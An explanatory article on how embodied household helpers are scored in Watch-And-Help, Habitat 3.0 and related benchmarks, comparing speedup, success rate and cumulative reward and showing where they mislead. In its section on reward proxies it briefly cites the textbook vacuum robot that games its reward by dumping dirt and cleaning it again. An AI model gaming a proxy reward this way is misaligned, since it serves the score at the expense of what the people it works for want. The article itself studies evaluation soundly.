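# Measuring whether a household helper helps: speedup, success rate, cumulative reward and what they miss

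## What is an embodied helper, and how is it tested?

An embodied helper is an AI agent with a real or simulated body that acts in the same space as the person it assists. It could be a robot that carries plates to the table while its owner lays out the forks, or a software character that does the same in a simulated kitchen. Researchers commonly test such helpers by giving a person a household chore and checking whether the person finishes it more often, or sooner, with the helper than alone.

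AI researchers also use "embodied" more broadly. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) applies it to on-screen avatars and smart glasses as well as robots. It excludes agents that exist only on the web without a visual form, and robots and drones that merely follow remote commands or fixed instructions. Smart glasses can advise someone who is laying a table, but a household helper can lift the plates itself, so it can also put one in the wrong place or stand in the way.

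Suppose a person wants to set a table for two. She needs two plates, two forks and two wine glasses, which are in different parts of the apartment, some behind closed doors. A helper is with her, but nobody has told it what she is doing. If it works out that she is setting the table, it can bring the plates to the table while she collects the forks and glasses, but if it concludes that she is loading the dishwasher, it will take the plates there instead.

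### The Watch-And-Help task

In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of situation into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing helpers. They call the person Alice and the helper Bob. Each task has two stages.

In the Watch stage, Bob sees Alice do the whole chore once and has to infer her goal. In the Help stage, the simulator puts them both in a different apartment, with the objects in new starting positions. Bob then works with Alice to reach the same goal in as few steps as possible.

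Bob cannot simply replay the demonstration, because he is now in a different apartment. Alice may have taken the plates from a cabinet by the sink, but they may be somewhere else in the new apartment. Only the goal stays the same, which is to put two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the dinner table.

The simulator, VirtualHome-Social, has seven apartments. Puig and colleagues reserve two of them for the Help stage of the test tasks, so no helper has trained there. Bob can see Alice's true goal in the 1,011 training tasks, but not in the two test sets of 100 tasks each. Each goal in the first test set involves a single household activity, while each goal in the second combines two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. The particular combinations that make up the goals in both test sets are new to Bob.

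### Goals, steps and the end of an episode

A goal in Watch-And-Help is a list of goal predicates, each with a count. A goal predicate is a checkable statement about where an object must end up. In the benchmark's notation, the table for two looks like this:

`ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(fork, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 2`

The names refer to classes of object, so any two plates will do. Alices with different tastes have different goals. For example, one wants wine glasses and another wants water glasses. Each goal has two to eight predicates, drawn from 30 types in five groups.

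| Activity | Conditions from which a goal can draw |
|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table |
| Put away groceries | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge |
| Prepare a meal | A coffee pot and the same foods and drinks on the dinner table |
| Wash dishes | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses in the dishwasher |
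| Read a book | Alice holding a book and sitting on the sofa; cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine on the coffee table |

Setting the table and washing dishes involve the same four classes of object, so someone who sees Alice pick up a plate cannot tell which chore she has begun. The chores in the table are also narrow. Preparing a meal involves no cooking, and washing dishes means putting them in the dishwasher. Every predicate concerns the location of an object, except for two conditions about Alice's own body. Bob cannot meet those two conditions for her. For example, it can bring the snacks, but Alice has to sit on the sofa herself.

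An episode is one attempt at one task. It is divided into steps, and at each step Alice and Bob each take one action at the same time, such as opening a cabinet, grabbing a fork or putting it down. Walking covers one meter per step. Suppose Alice is at the table and the nearest plate is in a closed cabinet five meters away. She needs five steps to reach the cabinet, one to open it, one to grab the plate, five to walk back and one to put the plate down, for a total of 13 steps. At each step an agent has an average of 167 possible actions to choose from, so even a short errand gives it many chances to choose badly.

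Neither Alice nor Bob can see the whole home. Alice sees the objects in the room where she is standing, except those inside closed containers, and Bob has a separate view with similar limits. Bob may therefore know where the forks are while Alice is still looking for them. Researchers call this partial observation. It makes searching a large part of most chores, so Bob may help as much by finding objects as by moving them.

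The episode ends in success as soon as every predicate in Alice's goal holds, or in failure if that has not happened after 250 steps. A table missing one fork at step 250 is a failure, just like an empty table. The predicates also do not record who did the work, so the plates count whether Alice carried both, Bob carried both, or each carried one. The researchers use these results to calculate the success rate, the speedup over Alice working alone, and a cumulative reward that combines success with time.

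### Who plays Alice

Alice can be a planning program or a human player. The program is given its goal and a list of the objects, but not their locations. It starts by treating every possible location of an unseen object as equally likely and revises these probabilities as Alice looks around. If Alice opens a cabinet and finds no wine glass, the program rules out that cabinet as the glass's location.

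At each step the program picks one arrangement of the home that fits what Alice has seen so far. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out different orders for meeting the remaining predicates. For each predicate it works backwards from the desired result to an action that Alice can take now. Alice takes that action, and the program plans again at the next step, which lets her adapt to a helper. Once she sees that Bob has put a plate on the table, for example, she no longer plans to fetch it. Puig and colleagues also made her close containers that she has finished with, as people tend to do at home.

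A human player controls Alice by clicking on a visible object and choosing an action from a menu, or by moving with the arrow keys. The player has the same information, available actions and 250 steps as the program.

Alice, the simulated person in Watch-And-Help, may search the rooms in an odd order, but she never forgets what she came for. Many household benchmarks make the same assumption about the person being helped. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *HelpMeOut* that it does not hold for people with cognitive impairments or for older adults whose everyday activities go wrong in recognizable ways. Their benchmark has 20,000 paired activity episodes covering nine categories of error, and the agent has to notice as early as possible that the person has gone wrong. Watch-And-Help has no such task, because whatever Alice is trying to do is treated as correct and the only open question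 is how soon she achieves it. This is a serious restriction, because the people who most need help at home are often the least like Alice.

### Later versions of the task

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper sees no demonstration beforehand. It has to infer the person's goal from her actions while helping her.

In the online version, a table-setting goal specifies one, two or three place settings, water glasses or wine glasses, and the kitchen table or the coffee table, which makes 12 possible goals. Other chores have hundreds. If the person picks up two forks, the helper can guess that she wants two place settings, but it doesn't know which table she wants. In the researchers' example, it hands her two plates and lets her decide where they go. The helper has to act before it is certain if it is to save her time, but if it commits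 too early, it may have to carry everything back.

The online benchmark is still in use. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a helper that assigns probabilities to several possible goals. When the person takes a second plate, the helper raises the probability of goals that involve two plates and chooses what to fetch accordingly. However, the 2023 formulation lets both agents see the state of the entire home, whereas *MindZero* describes its household task as partially observable. Scores from the two papers may therefore not be directly comparable, even though the benchmark has the same name.

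According to *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), the agents in a third version, Communicative Watch-And-Help, receive a common goal at the start, so the helper doesn't have to guess it. They can also send each other short messages. The limit is again 250 steps. This version tests how well two agents divide up a known job, which is only part of what Bob has to do.

### The person's reward and the benchmark's score

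Bob's problem is an example of an assistance game, in which a person and a helper both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this game under the name in its title. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to that paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on helping an agent whose goal is hidden.

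When the home is in state s, the person takes an action h, the helper takes an action b, and both receive the reward R(s, h, b; θ). Here θ (theta) stands for what the person wants, such as wine glasses rather than water glasses. The person knows θ, but the helper starts with only a set of probabilities over its possible values. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward over the game, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses the same arrangement over repeated rounds, in which the assistant sees what the person does but not the preference behind it.

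A helper can share a person's reward without acquiring her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from someone's morning behavior that she wants coffee. The robot should try to get coffee for her, not for itself. They also point out that a person who knows a helper is learning has a reason to teach it. She might lay one complete place setting first to show the helper the pattern, even if another order would be quicker. The planning program that plays Alice pursues its goal efficiently and works around whatever Bob changes, without trying to teach Bob.

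In an assistance game, the reward covers everything the person cares about in the task, and a benchmark score is a proxy for that reward. Watch-And-Help represents Alice's wishes as a list of object locations and a step count. A real host might also want matching plates, closed cabinet doors, or the pleasure of choosing the glasses herself, but none of these affects the score.

A poor stand-in for what a person wants can reward the wrong behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. It earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. That strategy wouldn't work in Watch-And-Help, because the episode ends the first time the table is complete and every extra step lowers the cumulative reward. But a helper can still quickly put everything in the right place in a way the person would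 dislike.

Other researchers measure help differently. Laidlaw and colleagues made a game in which a person and an assistant build a house together in a Minecraft-like world. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. In Watch-And-Help, a plate in the wrong place lowers the score only through the time someone needs to put it right. If the goal did not involve that plate and nobody loses time over it, the mistake does not affect the score.

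### With the helper and without

Even a perfect measure of how the chore went would not show whether Bob helped, because Alice might have done just as well alone. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, gives the example of a young child who wants to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down. Whether the child helped depends on how the trip went compared with how it would have gone without the child. The paper's model of how people judge such cases removes the helper from the scene and simulates how the other agent would have done.

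Builders of household benchmarks run the same task with and without the helper. The published code for Watch-And-Help, for example, has one script for Alice alone and others for Alice with different versions of Bob. All the scores are meant to show how the chore went with the helper compared with how it would have gone without it.

How much Bob helps Alice can differ even when he does the same thing. Suppose he brings two plates to the table. If they were in the cabinet where Alice was about to get the wine glasses, she could have taken them herself with a few extra steps. If they were in a room she had no other reason to enter, Bob saved her a trip and perhaps a long search. Bob put two plates on the table in both cases, so an observer would need to know how Alice manages alone to tell how much he helped.

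## How are success rate, speedup and cumulative reward calculated, and when do they disagree?

Suppose Alice needs 120 steps to set a table for two alone, and 80 steps to set the same table in the same apartment with Bob's help. Puig and colleagues calculate a success rate, a speedup and a cumulative reward from pairs of episodes like these. The scores can disagree about whether Bob helped, because failures, slowdowns and long chores affect each score differently.

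### Three scores for one table

Success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. Alice finished both with and without Bob, so her success rate is 100% either way and doesn't reflect the 40 steps he saved her. Puig and colleagues run each of 100 test tasks five times with different random seeds (starting numbers for the programs' random choices). That makes 500 episodes, so each failure lowers the success rate by 0.2 percentage points.

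Speedup compares the lengths of the two episodes:

`speedup = L_alone / L_helped − 1`

`L_alone` is the number of steps Alice takes alone, and `L_helped` is the number she takes with Bob. For the table, the speedup is 120/80 − 1 = 0.5, which means that Alice works at one and a half times her solo pace. This is easy to confuse with the fraction of time she saves, which is only a third. A speedup of zero means that Bob made no difference, and a negative one means that the chore took longer with him.

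Cumulative reward gives one point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.004 for every step:

`success at step T: reward = 1 − 0.004 × T`

`failure at step 250: reward = −1`

Alice's cumulative reward is 0.52 alone and 0.68 with Bob. Each step subtracts 0.004 and reaching the goal adds 1, so an episode that fails after 250 steps scores −1, and one that succeeds on the last step scores 0.

| What happens | Success | Speedup | Cumulative reward |
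|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sets the table alone in 120 steps | Yes | 0 (the baseline) | 0.52 |
| Bob brings the plates and they finish at step 80 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Bob first puts the plates in the dishwasher and they finish at step 200 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| One fork is still missing at step 250 | No | −0.52, if the episode counts as 250 steps | −1 |

The last two rows show how differently the step limit affects the scores. Speedup is only 0.12 lower when the table is one fork short at step 250 than when it is finished at step 200, while cumulative reward is 1.2 lower.

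Only speedup includes a comparison with Alice working alone. A success rate of 90% or a cumulative reward of 0.68 could mean that Bob helped or that he hindered, depending on what Alice scores without him, so a reader has to look up her solo score and subtract it.

### The price of a failure

A success at step 100 earns 0.6 and a failure earns −1. At 0.004 points per step, the 1.6-point difference equals the penalty for 400 steps, which is more than a whole episode can contain. The failed episode ran 150 steps longer than the successful one, and the missing point for the goal equals the penalty for the other 250.

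A failure earns the same cumulative reward as Alice would get for finishing at step 500, twice the limit. The formula gives 1 − 0.004 × 500, or −1, in that case. An average reward of 0.4 therefore corresponds to an average length of 150 steps, with each failure counted as 500.

At this exchange rate, small savings on other tasks can make up for a failure. If Bob ruins one task that Alice would have finished at step 100, he can offset it by saving her 20 steps on each of 20 other tasks. For a real host with guests at the door, an unfinished table may be worse than any number of slow ones. If nobody is waiting, though, 400 steps is a large penalty for one missing fork, since fetching an object from a closed cabinet five meters away takes 13.

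The rate also depends on the step limit, because the penalty of 0.004 per step is 1 divided by the 250-step limit. With a limit of 500 steps and a penalty of 0.002, a failure would count as 1,000 steps, and losing a success at step 100 would lower the reward by as much as 900 extra steps, instead of 400.

Puig and colleagues used a different reward to train the part of a learning-based Bob that chooses what to do next. It received 2 points whenever either agent met a goal predicate and lost 0.1 for each step, so meeting one predicate offset the penalty for 20 steps. There was no bonus for meeting the last predicate. If the table ends up one fork short, Bob earns most of the available points under this rule but the minimum under the rule the benchmark uses to score the finished helper.

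### Averaging over many tasks

Averaging speedups across tasks can make a helper look useful even when he increases the total time. Suppose Alice has two tasks that each take her 100 steps alone. With Bob, the first takes 50 steps and the second takes 200. The speedups are +1 and −0.5, so the average is +0.25. But Alice has spent 250 steps on the two tasks instead of 200, which is 25% more.

This happens because speedup divides by the helped time. It can rise without limit as the helped time shrinks, but it stays above −1 however long the chore takes. Time saved, `1 − L_helped / L_alone`, has the opposite bias, since it stays below 1 but can fall without limit as the helped time grows.

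A third option is the logarithm of the ratio, `ln(L_alone / L_helped)`, which gives halving and doubling the same size with opposite signs.

| Measure | 100 steps become 50 | 100 steps become 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Time saved | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Log ratio | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

On the same two episodes, Bob comes out as a help, a hindrance or neither, depending on the measure. The log ratio of zero is wrong for someone who cares about her total time, which went up, even though the measure's symmetry makes it look the fairest. Average time saved is correct for her here, but only because both tasks took 100 steps alone. When solo lengths differ, she should add up the steps with and without Bob and compare the totals. The log ratio is suited to measuring the factor by which Bob typically changes the length of a chore.

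Random variation in how long Alice takes can also make the average speedup positive when the helper does nothing. Suppose Alice is equally likely to take 50 or 150 steps to find and set out everything, depending on which room she searches first, and Bob does nothing. If researchers compare one solo run with one "helped" run, there are four equally likely pairs, with speedups of 0, 0, +2 and −0.67. The average is +0.33.

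Repeating the task reduces this bias if researchers average the helped runs before they divide. In the same example, the idle Bob's expected speedup falls to about 0.10 with three runs and 0.06 with five. Watch-And-Help uses five runs per task and the online version uses three. Zhang and colleagues also average over three runs per episode in their tests on the online version, to reduce variance. Repetition doesn't reduce the bias if researchers calculate a speedup for each run and then average the speedups, and the two benchmark papers do not specify the order. The example is extreme, but the simulated Alice plans partly at random, so some upward bias is likely in any average of single-run ratios.

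Speedup and cumulative reward can also rank two helpers in opposite orders when every task is completed. Suppose one task takes 20 steps without help and another takes 200. The first helper cuts the short task to 10 steps and doesn't change the long one, so its average speedup is 0.5. The second helper cuts the long task to 150 steps and doesn't change the short one, so its average speedup is 0.17. But the second helper saves 50 steps and the first saves only 10, so the second has the larger gain in cumulative reward, 0.10 per task against 0.02. The rankings differ because average speedup weights all tasks equally, whatever their length, while cumulative reward weights all steps equally.

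### What the step limit hides

The limit of 250 steps restricts how low speedup can go. If Alice needs 50 steps alone, the lowest possible speedup is 50/250 − 1, or −0.8. If she needs 100 steps, it is −0.6, and if she needs 200, it is −0.2. A helper that would have let her finish at step 251 gets the same score as one that would have delayed her much longer.

Puig and colleagues describe such an endless episode, in which Bob has the wrong goal and keeps taking a wine glass to the dishwasher while the simulated Alice keeps trying to put it on the table. Neither gives way, so the slowdown has no upper bound, and the measured value is finite only because the episode stops at the step limit.

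The floor is highest for the longest chores, so an average over long chores can miss a great deal of harm. The limit can also make help look smaller than it is. If Alice would need 400 steps alone but finishes in 200 with Bob's help, the recorded speedup is 0.25 instead of the true 1, because her solo episode stops at step 250.

The average therefore depends on how failed episodes are counted, which neither the paper nor the instructions that Puig and colleagues published with their code explain. The formula uses episode length, which suggests that a failure counts as 250 steps, but the average may instead include only successes.

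Leaving failed tasks out of the average speedup can hide the harm a helper does. Suppose Alice completes ten tasks alone in 100 steps each. With Bob, she completes nine of them in 80 steps each but fails the tenth because of him. The speedup is 0.25 on each of the nine successes and −0.6 on the failure, so the average is 0.165 over all ten tasks and 0.25 over the successes alone. Average cumulative reward falls from 0.60 to 0.51 with Bob, even though average speedup is positive whether or not the failure is counted.

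### The two-activity test

Success rate and speedup also disagreed in Watch-And-Help's harder test set, where each goal combines two household activities. The simulated Alice succeeded in 95.4% of episodes alone, but in 88.6% with the best-performing helper, a planning program that first inferred her goal from the demonstration. Yet Puig and colleagues report a speedup of 0.21 for the same helper, with a standard error of 0.04.

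If both percentages cover all 500 runs, Alice finished 477 alone and 443 with Bob, so her failures rose by 34, from 23 to 57. Bob may have spoiled more than 34 runs and rescued others that Alice would have failed alone, but we can't tell from the averages which runs changed.

Puig and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors in goal recognition. When each goal involved a single activity, 85% of the conditions Bob inferred were correct, and he found 96% of Alice's actual conditions. With two activities, these figures dropped to 68% and 64%.

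If Bob often speeds Alice up but sometimes stops her from finishing, the success rate can fall while the average speedup stays positive, because the step limit caps how much each failure lowers the average. Suppose a task takes Alice 150 steps alone. If Bob makes her fail, the speedup is −0.4 at worst, and helping her finish another 150-step task in 107 steps would offset that.

Did Bob help overall? Cumulative reward ought to settle it, but for this test set the researchers report only success rate and speedup. A rough calculation shows what the reward might have been. Assume that every successful solo episode takes the same number of steps, L, and that every successful helped episode takes L/1.21. Each failure earns −1. The average rewards are then:

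`alone: 0.954 × (1 − 0.004 × L) − 0.046`

`with Bob: 0.886 × (1 − 0.004 × L / 1.21) − 0.114`

The two are equal when L is about 153 steps. Bob lowers Alice's reward if her tasks are shorter than that and raises it if they are longer.

| Steps in a successful solo episode | Average reward alone | Average reward with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 153 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

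Bob does better on long tasks because the same speedup saves more steps. A speedup of 0.21 saves 17 steps on a 100-step task and 35 on a 200-step task. A failure also loses less reward when the success would have come late anyway.

The calculation is only illustrative because real episodes vary in length and the harder ones are more likely to fail. It also assumes that the 0.21 describes successful episodes. If failed helped episodes were included in that average as 250 steps, the successful ones must have been faster than L/1.21 for the average to reach 0.21, and the break-even point drops to about 125 steps. In either case, the published figures do not determine whether Bob raised or lowered the cumulative reward. The speedup alone suggests that he was moderately helpful, but the success rate was lower with his help.

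### A helper that more than doubles the pace

Puig and colleagues also tested a helper that knew the true goal from the start, to find out how much help was possible in the online version of the benchmark. Its speedup was 1.29, which means that a chore that took the simulated person 100 steps alone would take about 44 with its help.

Two equally fast workers who share a job perfectly should finish in half the time, which is a speedup of 1. Puig and colleagues do not discuss why their figure is higher, but the way the simulator counts walking may explain it.

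Suppose a table is in the middle of a long apartment, with a plate 10 meters to its left and a wine glass 10 meters to its right. Alice starts beside the plate. Alone, she needs 12 steps to pick it up, carry it to the table and put it down. She then needs 10 steps to walk to the glass and another 12 to bring it back, for a total of 34. If Bob starts beside the glass, they each make one delivery at the same time and finish after 12 steps. The speedup is 34/12 − 1, or 1.83. Bob makes one of the two deliveries, and his starting position also removes Alice's 10-step walk to the glass.

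Averaging may also explain some of the excess, because speedup weights large gains more heavily than equally large losses and random variation pushes it upwards. Two other explanations are less convincing. A helper can shorten the search for missing objects in the original Watch-And-Help, but not in the online version, where both agents see the whole home. Handing objects over can also save walking, as when Puig and colleagues' new helper passes an apple to a person already standing next to the fridge. But the helper that knew the goal used the older planner from Watch-And-Help, which works directly towards the goal's conditions, so it probably rarely handed objects over.

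Puig and colleagues treat 1.29 as an upper bound on helping performance. It is a practical ceiling for helpers that have to infer the goal, but a better planner with the same knowledge might exceed it. Comparing it with the 0.21 from the two-activity test doesn't measure progress, because in that test the chores were different, both agents could see everything, and the helper didn't have to guess.

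How close a helper comes to the ceiling also depends on the measure. A helper with a speedup of 0.6 reaches 47% of the ceiling of 1.29. Measured by time saved, the same helper reaches two-thirds of the ceiling, because it cuts the chore's time by 37.5% and the ceiling is 56.3%.

### Steps saved and partial credit

Some benchmarks use a difference instead of a ratio. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) introduces HumanStepSaved, the number of steps in the solo run minus the number in the assisted run, and reports its average alongside the success rate. The example in our table has a HumanStepSaved of 40. In the earlier pair of tasks, Alice's steps fell from 100 to 50 in one and rose from 100 to 200 in the other, so the savings are +50 and −100. Their average is −25, which is consistent with the increase in Alice's total time.

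The planner in the online Watch-And-Help helper chooses actions by a similar quantity, the expected number of steps saved, although the benchmark scores the helper by a ratio. For example, to evaluate fetching a plate, the planner estimates how many steps sooner the plate would reach its destination than if the person fetched it herself, then multiplies that saving by the probability that she needs the plate.

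Steps saved are hard to compare between simulators because the size of a step differs. Walking one meter takes one step in Watch-And-Help. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a benchmark for long household tasks, counts a step for every 0.25 meters, so saving 40 steps there may be a much smaller gain than saving 40 in Watch-And-Help. The benchmark also reports success and step count separately, so readers don't have to work out how many steps a failure is equivalent to.

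An alternative to success rate is the share of the goal that Alice and Bob completed. For the table with one fork missing, they have put five of the six objects in place, so they would get 83% instead of zero. This removes the sudden drop at the step limit and separates a near miss from an empty table. But it gives every object the same weight, even though the last fork may have been harder to find than the others. Like success rate, it also has to be compared with Alice's solo result.

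In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025), "percent complete" is the fraction of episodes in which the agent completed the whole task, not partial credit for unfinished tasks. Watch-And-Help calls this fraction the success rate, but the 2025 paper uses "success rate" for a separate measure taken within an episode. Its experiments also gave each model ten hours instead of a fixed number of episodes, so the averages for the slower reasoning models are based on fewer episodes.

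All these scores describe the chore as a whole. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes evaluation for concentrating on cumulative reward and task completion, and adds six measures of how much the helper contributed and whether the person needed its help.

### Two efficiency scores from Habitat 3.0

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which a robot shares a home with a simulated or real person. The paper uses two efficiency scores that look alike but measure different things.

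One is success weighted by path steps, which they use when the robot has to find a person who is walking around the home:

`score = S × l / max(l, p)`

S is 1 if the robot finds the person and 0 if it does not. p is the number of steps the robot takes, and l is the fewest steps it would need if it had a map and knew the person's route in advance. If l is 40 and the robot finds the person in 50 steps, it scores 40/50, or 0.8. If it takes 80 steps, it scores 0.5, and if it never finds the person, it scores 0.

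This puts success and speed on one scale from 0 to 1, and a single lucky run can't dominate an average. But it compares the result with that of a perfect robot, so the score can't show whether anyone was better off. Suppose we applied it to the table and the best possible team needed 60 steps. Alice and Bob took 80, so they would score 0.75. They would get that score if Alice needed 120 steps alone and Bob helped her, but also if she needed only 70 and he slowed her down.

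The other score, relative efficiency, does compare the team with the person alone. The robot and the person have to move two objects to new places. If they need half as many steps together as the person needs alone, their relative efficiency is 200%. This is speedup on another scale, where 100% is a speedup of zero and 150% is a speedup of 0.5.

The formula printed in the paper does not match this example. It divides the person's solo steps by the larger of the team's steps and the maximum allowed. The team can never exceed the maximum, so the divisor would always be the maximum. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a person who needed 400 steps alone and 200 with the robot would score 40%, not 200%. No team could score above 100%, yet the paper reports values as high as 159%. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, and the results make sense if the divisor is the team's number of steps.

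In trials with real people, the same person could not fairly do one episode both with and without the robot, because people get better at a task when they repeat it. The researchers instead used a statistical model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between participants and between homes, and divided the average without the robot by the average with it. The estimates were 1,253 steps alone and 937 with one of the robots, which gives a relative efficiency of 134%, or a speedup of 0.34.

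A ratio of averages like this one can differ from an average of ratios. For the two tasks that went from 100 steps to 50 and to 200, the average of the ratios is 125%, while the ratio of the averages is 100/125, or 80%. The 80% correctly shows that Alice spent more time in total. The 134% therefore avoids the upward bias of averaging single-episode speedups, but it isn't directly comparable with the percentages from the same paper's automated tests, where the researchers could calculate a ratio for each episode.

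Success and speed also clearly disagreed in those automated tests. The researchers trained several robots and paired them with ten simulated partners, most of whom were new to them. The robot that had trained with a partner who always moved the same object had the highest average relative efficiency, about 110%, but completed only about 50% of episodes. Robots that had trained with three or four kinds of partner completed about 72%, but their relative efficiency was 102% to 104%.

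The first robot had learned to move whichever object its training partner left alone. It almost always succeeded and saved many steps with new partners who behaved like the training partner, but it almost never succeeded with those who went for the object the robot had learned to move. Its average of 110% combines these two groups, so a person who took it home would get either a great deal of help or hardly any.

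## What counts as the person acting alone, and how is time counted?

Bob's speedup depends as much on Alice's solo time as on what he does. In the table-setting example, the speedup of 0.5 would fall to zero if Alice needed 80 steps alone instead of 120. If her solo time is overestimated by 10%, a helper who saves no time gets a speedup of 0.10.

When a program plays Alice, researchers can reset the apartment and erase everything the program has learned about it, so the solo and helped runs start out equal. They can't make a real person forget the apartment, so trials with people have measured the solo baseline in different ways.

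### Who supplies the solo runs

For the human trial in Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues recruited six people to do 30 tasks alone and twelve people to do the same tasks with a helper. Two people did each task alone, and their average step count was the baseline for that task. Because the groups were separate, nobody in the helped group had already done the task alone, but one group may have been better at the controls. If the six people working alone were 10% slower than the other twelve would have been alone, even a helper that did nothing would appear to help. The trial compared three versions of the helper against the same baseline, so an error like this could make all three look useful without changing their ranking.

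Practice probably had a smaller effect. Everyone had a short tutorial. Participants working alone then did ten tasks each on average, and those with a helper did seven or eight. The test tasks use only two apartments, so both groups returned to the same rooms several times and could learn where the cabinets were, even though the objects had moved. Participants working alone had slightly more chance to learn this, which would make Bob look slightly worse.

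In the 2023 trial of the online version, Puig and colleagues had ten participants complete 40 trials on ten episodes, each time working either alone or with one of three helpers. Drawing the solo and helped trials from the same pool of people reduces the risk that one group is more skilled. But 40 trials over ten episodes and four conditions leave only one for each combination, so each episode's baseline is probably a single attempt. If the person who made it got lost, all three helpers would look good on that episode. Participants did four trials each on average, so much of the data comes from people who were still getting used to the task. They didn't know which helper they had, but they could see whether they had one, which may have changed how they worked.

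Zhang and colleagues define the solo time as the time the person needs while the helper stays still. This keeps the scene the same in both runs, so the speedup measures what the helper's actions add. But a motionless robot can still block a doorway or a cabinet. Suppose Alice needs 100 steps in an apartment without a robot, 105 with an idle robot in her way, and 90 when the robot helps. The speedup is 0.17 compared with the idle robot and 0.11 compared with no robot. Someone deciding whether to get a robot needs the lower figure, because it compares having a robot with not having one.

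### Why a person can't start afresh

Comparing a person's time with a helper to her own time alone would remove differences in skill, but she remembers the first attempt when she makes the second. Suppose Alice sets the table alone in 120 steps, 40 of which she spends looking for things. She then repeats the task with a helper, Bob, who does nothing. Because she remembers where everything is, she finishes in 80 steps, and the measured speedup is 0.5.

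Researchers can randomise the order so that about half the participants start alone and half with Bob. Those who start with the idle Bob take 120 steps with him and then 80 alone, for a speedup of −0.33. Across both groups, the total number of steps is the same with and without Bob, so comparing totals shows, correctly, that he has no effect. The average speedup is still +0.08 because it is biased towards gains.

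Randomizing the order also can't correct for people learning different things in the two conditions. If Alice works with Bob first and he fetches the plates, she may never find out where they were, so she has to search for them when she later works alone. Someone who works alone first already knows the whole apartment when the helped run begins. Both effects make Bob seem more helpful than he is.

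Another solution is to give each person two chores of equal difficulty, one to do alone and one with help, but it is hard to tell which chores are equally difficult. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people working alone averaged 47 steps on two of the four tasks, 70 on another and 114 on the longest. Even the two 47-step tasks produced different speedups with the same helper, 0.08 and 0.15. That gap may be due to chance, but chores that take equally long alone can also offer different opportunities to help.

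Paired analysis compares results on the same task before averaging them, which can reduce uncertainty without adding participants. Zhang and colleagues compared their helper with one that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. Based on the published task averages, the standard error of the difference in speedup is about 0.09 if we treat the two sets of results as unrelated, and about 0.05 if we pair them by task. Pairing removes variation that affects both sides of the comparison, such as one task being easier to help with, but it can't remove a bias that affects only one side, such as practice.

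### What a dozen participants can show

Suppose twelve people each do one chore alone and a matched chore with Bob. Their speedups average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.40, so a result of 0.6 for one person and −0.2 for another would not be unusual. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true averages compatible with the data, is:

`0.20 ± 2.20 × 0.40 / √12 = 0.20 ± 0.25`

The true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05, where Bob slightly delays people, to 0.45, where he cuts their time by almost a third. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 64 people.

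Zhang and colleagues also recruited twelve people and report a speedup of 0.197 for their helper, with a standard error of 0.063. That standard error matches one calculated from the four task averages (0.375, 0.076, 0.155 and 0.183), not from the twelve people, so the result is less precise than it looks beside the example. With four values instead of twelve, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval rises from 2.20 to 3.18, and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.40.

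That interval mainly reflects how much the speedup varies from chore to chore. To predict results for new people as well as new chores, researchers need an analysis that allows for variation among both. The statistical model in the Habitat 3.0 trial came closer to this.

### Steps, seconds and the person's own time

Even a precise step count doesn't show how long the person waited. Many simulators freeze the home while the helper's model decides what to do, so a long pause doesn't lengthen the episode. This hardly mattered for the planner in the original Watch-And-Help, which took an average of 0.05 seconds to replan. Helpers built on large language models can take much longer. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), Zheng, Mao and colleagues measured average delays of 2.5 to 14.4 seconds per decision for language-model agents that rescued objects from simulated fires, floods and winds.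 Planning calls in the robot experiments in *MAESTRO* (2025) took an average of 16.1 seconds.

Steps are only one way to measure time. Wall-clock time runs from the start of the chore to the end, including every pause. The person's active time includes only what she spends walking, searching or handling things.

Suppose each step takes one second, and Alice needs 100 steps alone and 80 with Bob. Bob runs ten errands of eight seconds each. He thinks for four seconds before each one, the average delay that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

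| Situation | Steps | Wall-clock time | Alice's active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice works alone | 100 | 100 s | 100 s |
| Alice waits whenever Bob thinks | 80 | 120 s | 80 s |
| Alice keeps working while Bob thinks | 86 | 86 s | 86 s |
| Bob plans each errand during the one before | 80 | 84 s | 80 s |

If Alice waits, the benchmark records a 20% saving in steps and a speedup of 0.25. But the chore takes 20% longer in wall-clock time, a speedup of −0.17. Alice does 20 seconds less work but finishes 20 seconds later. To break even, Bob would have to think for no more than two seconds per errand.

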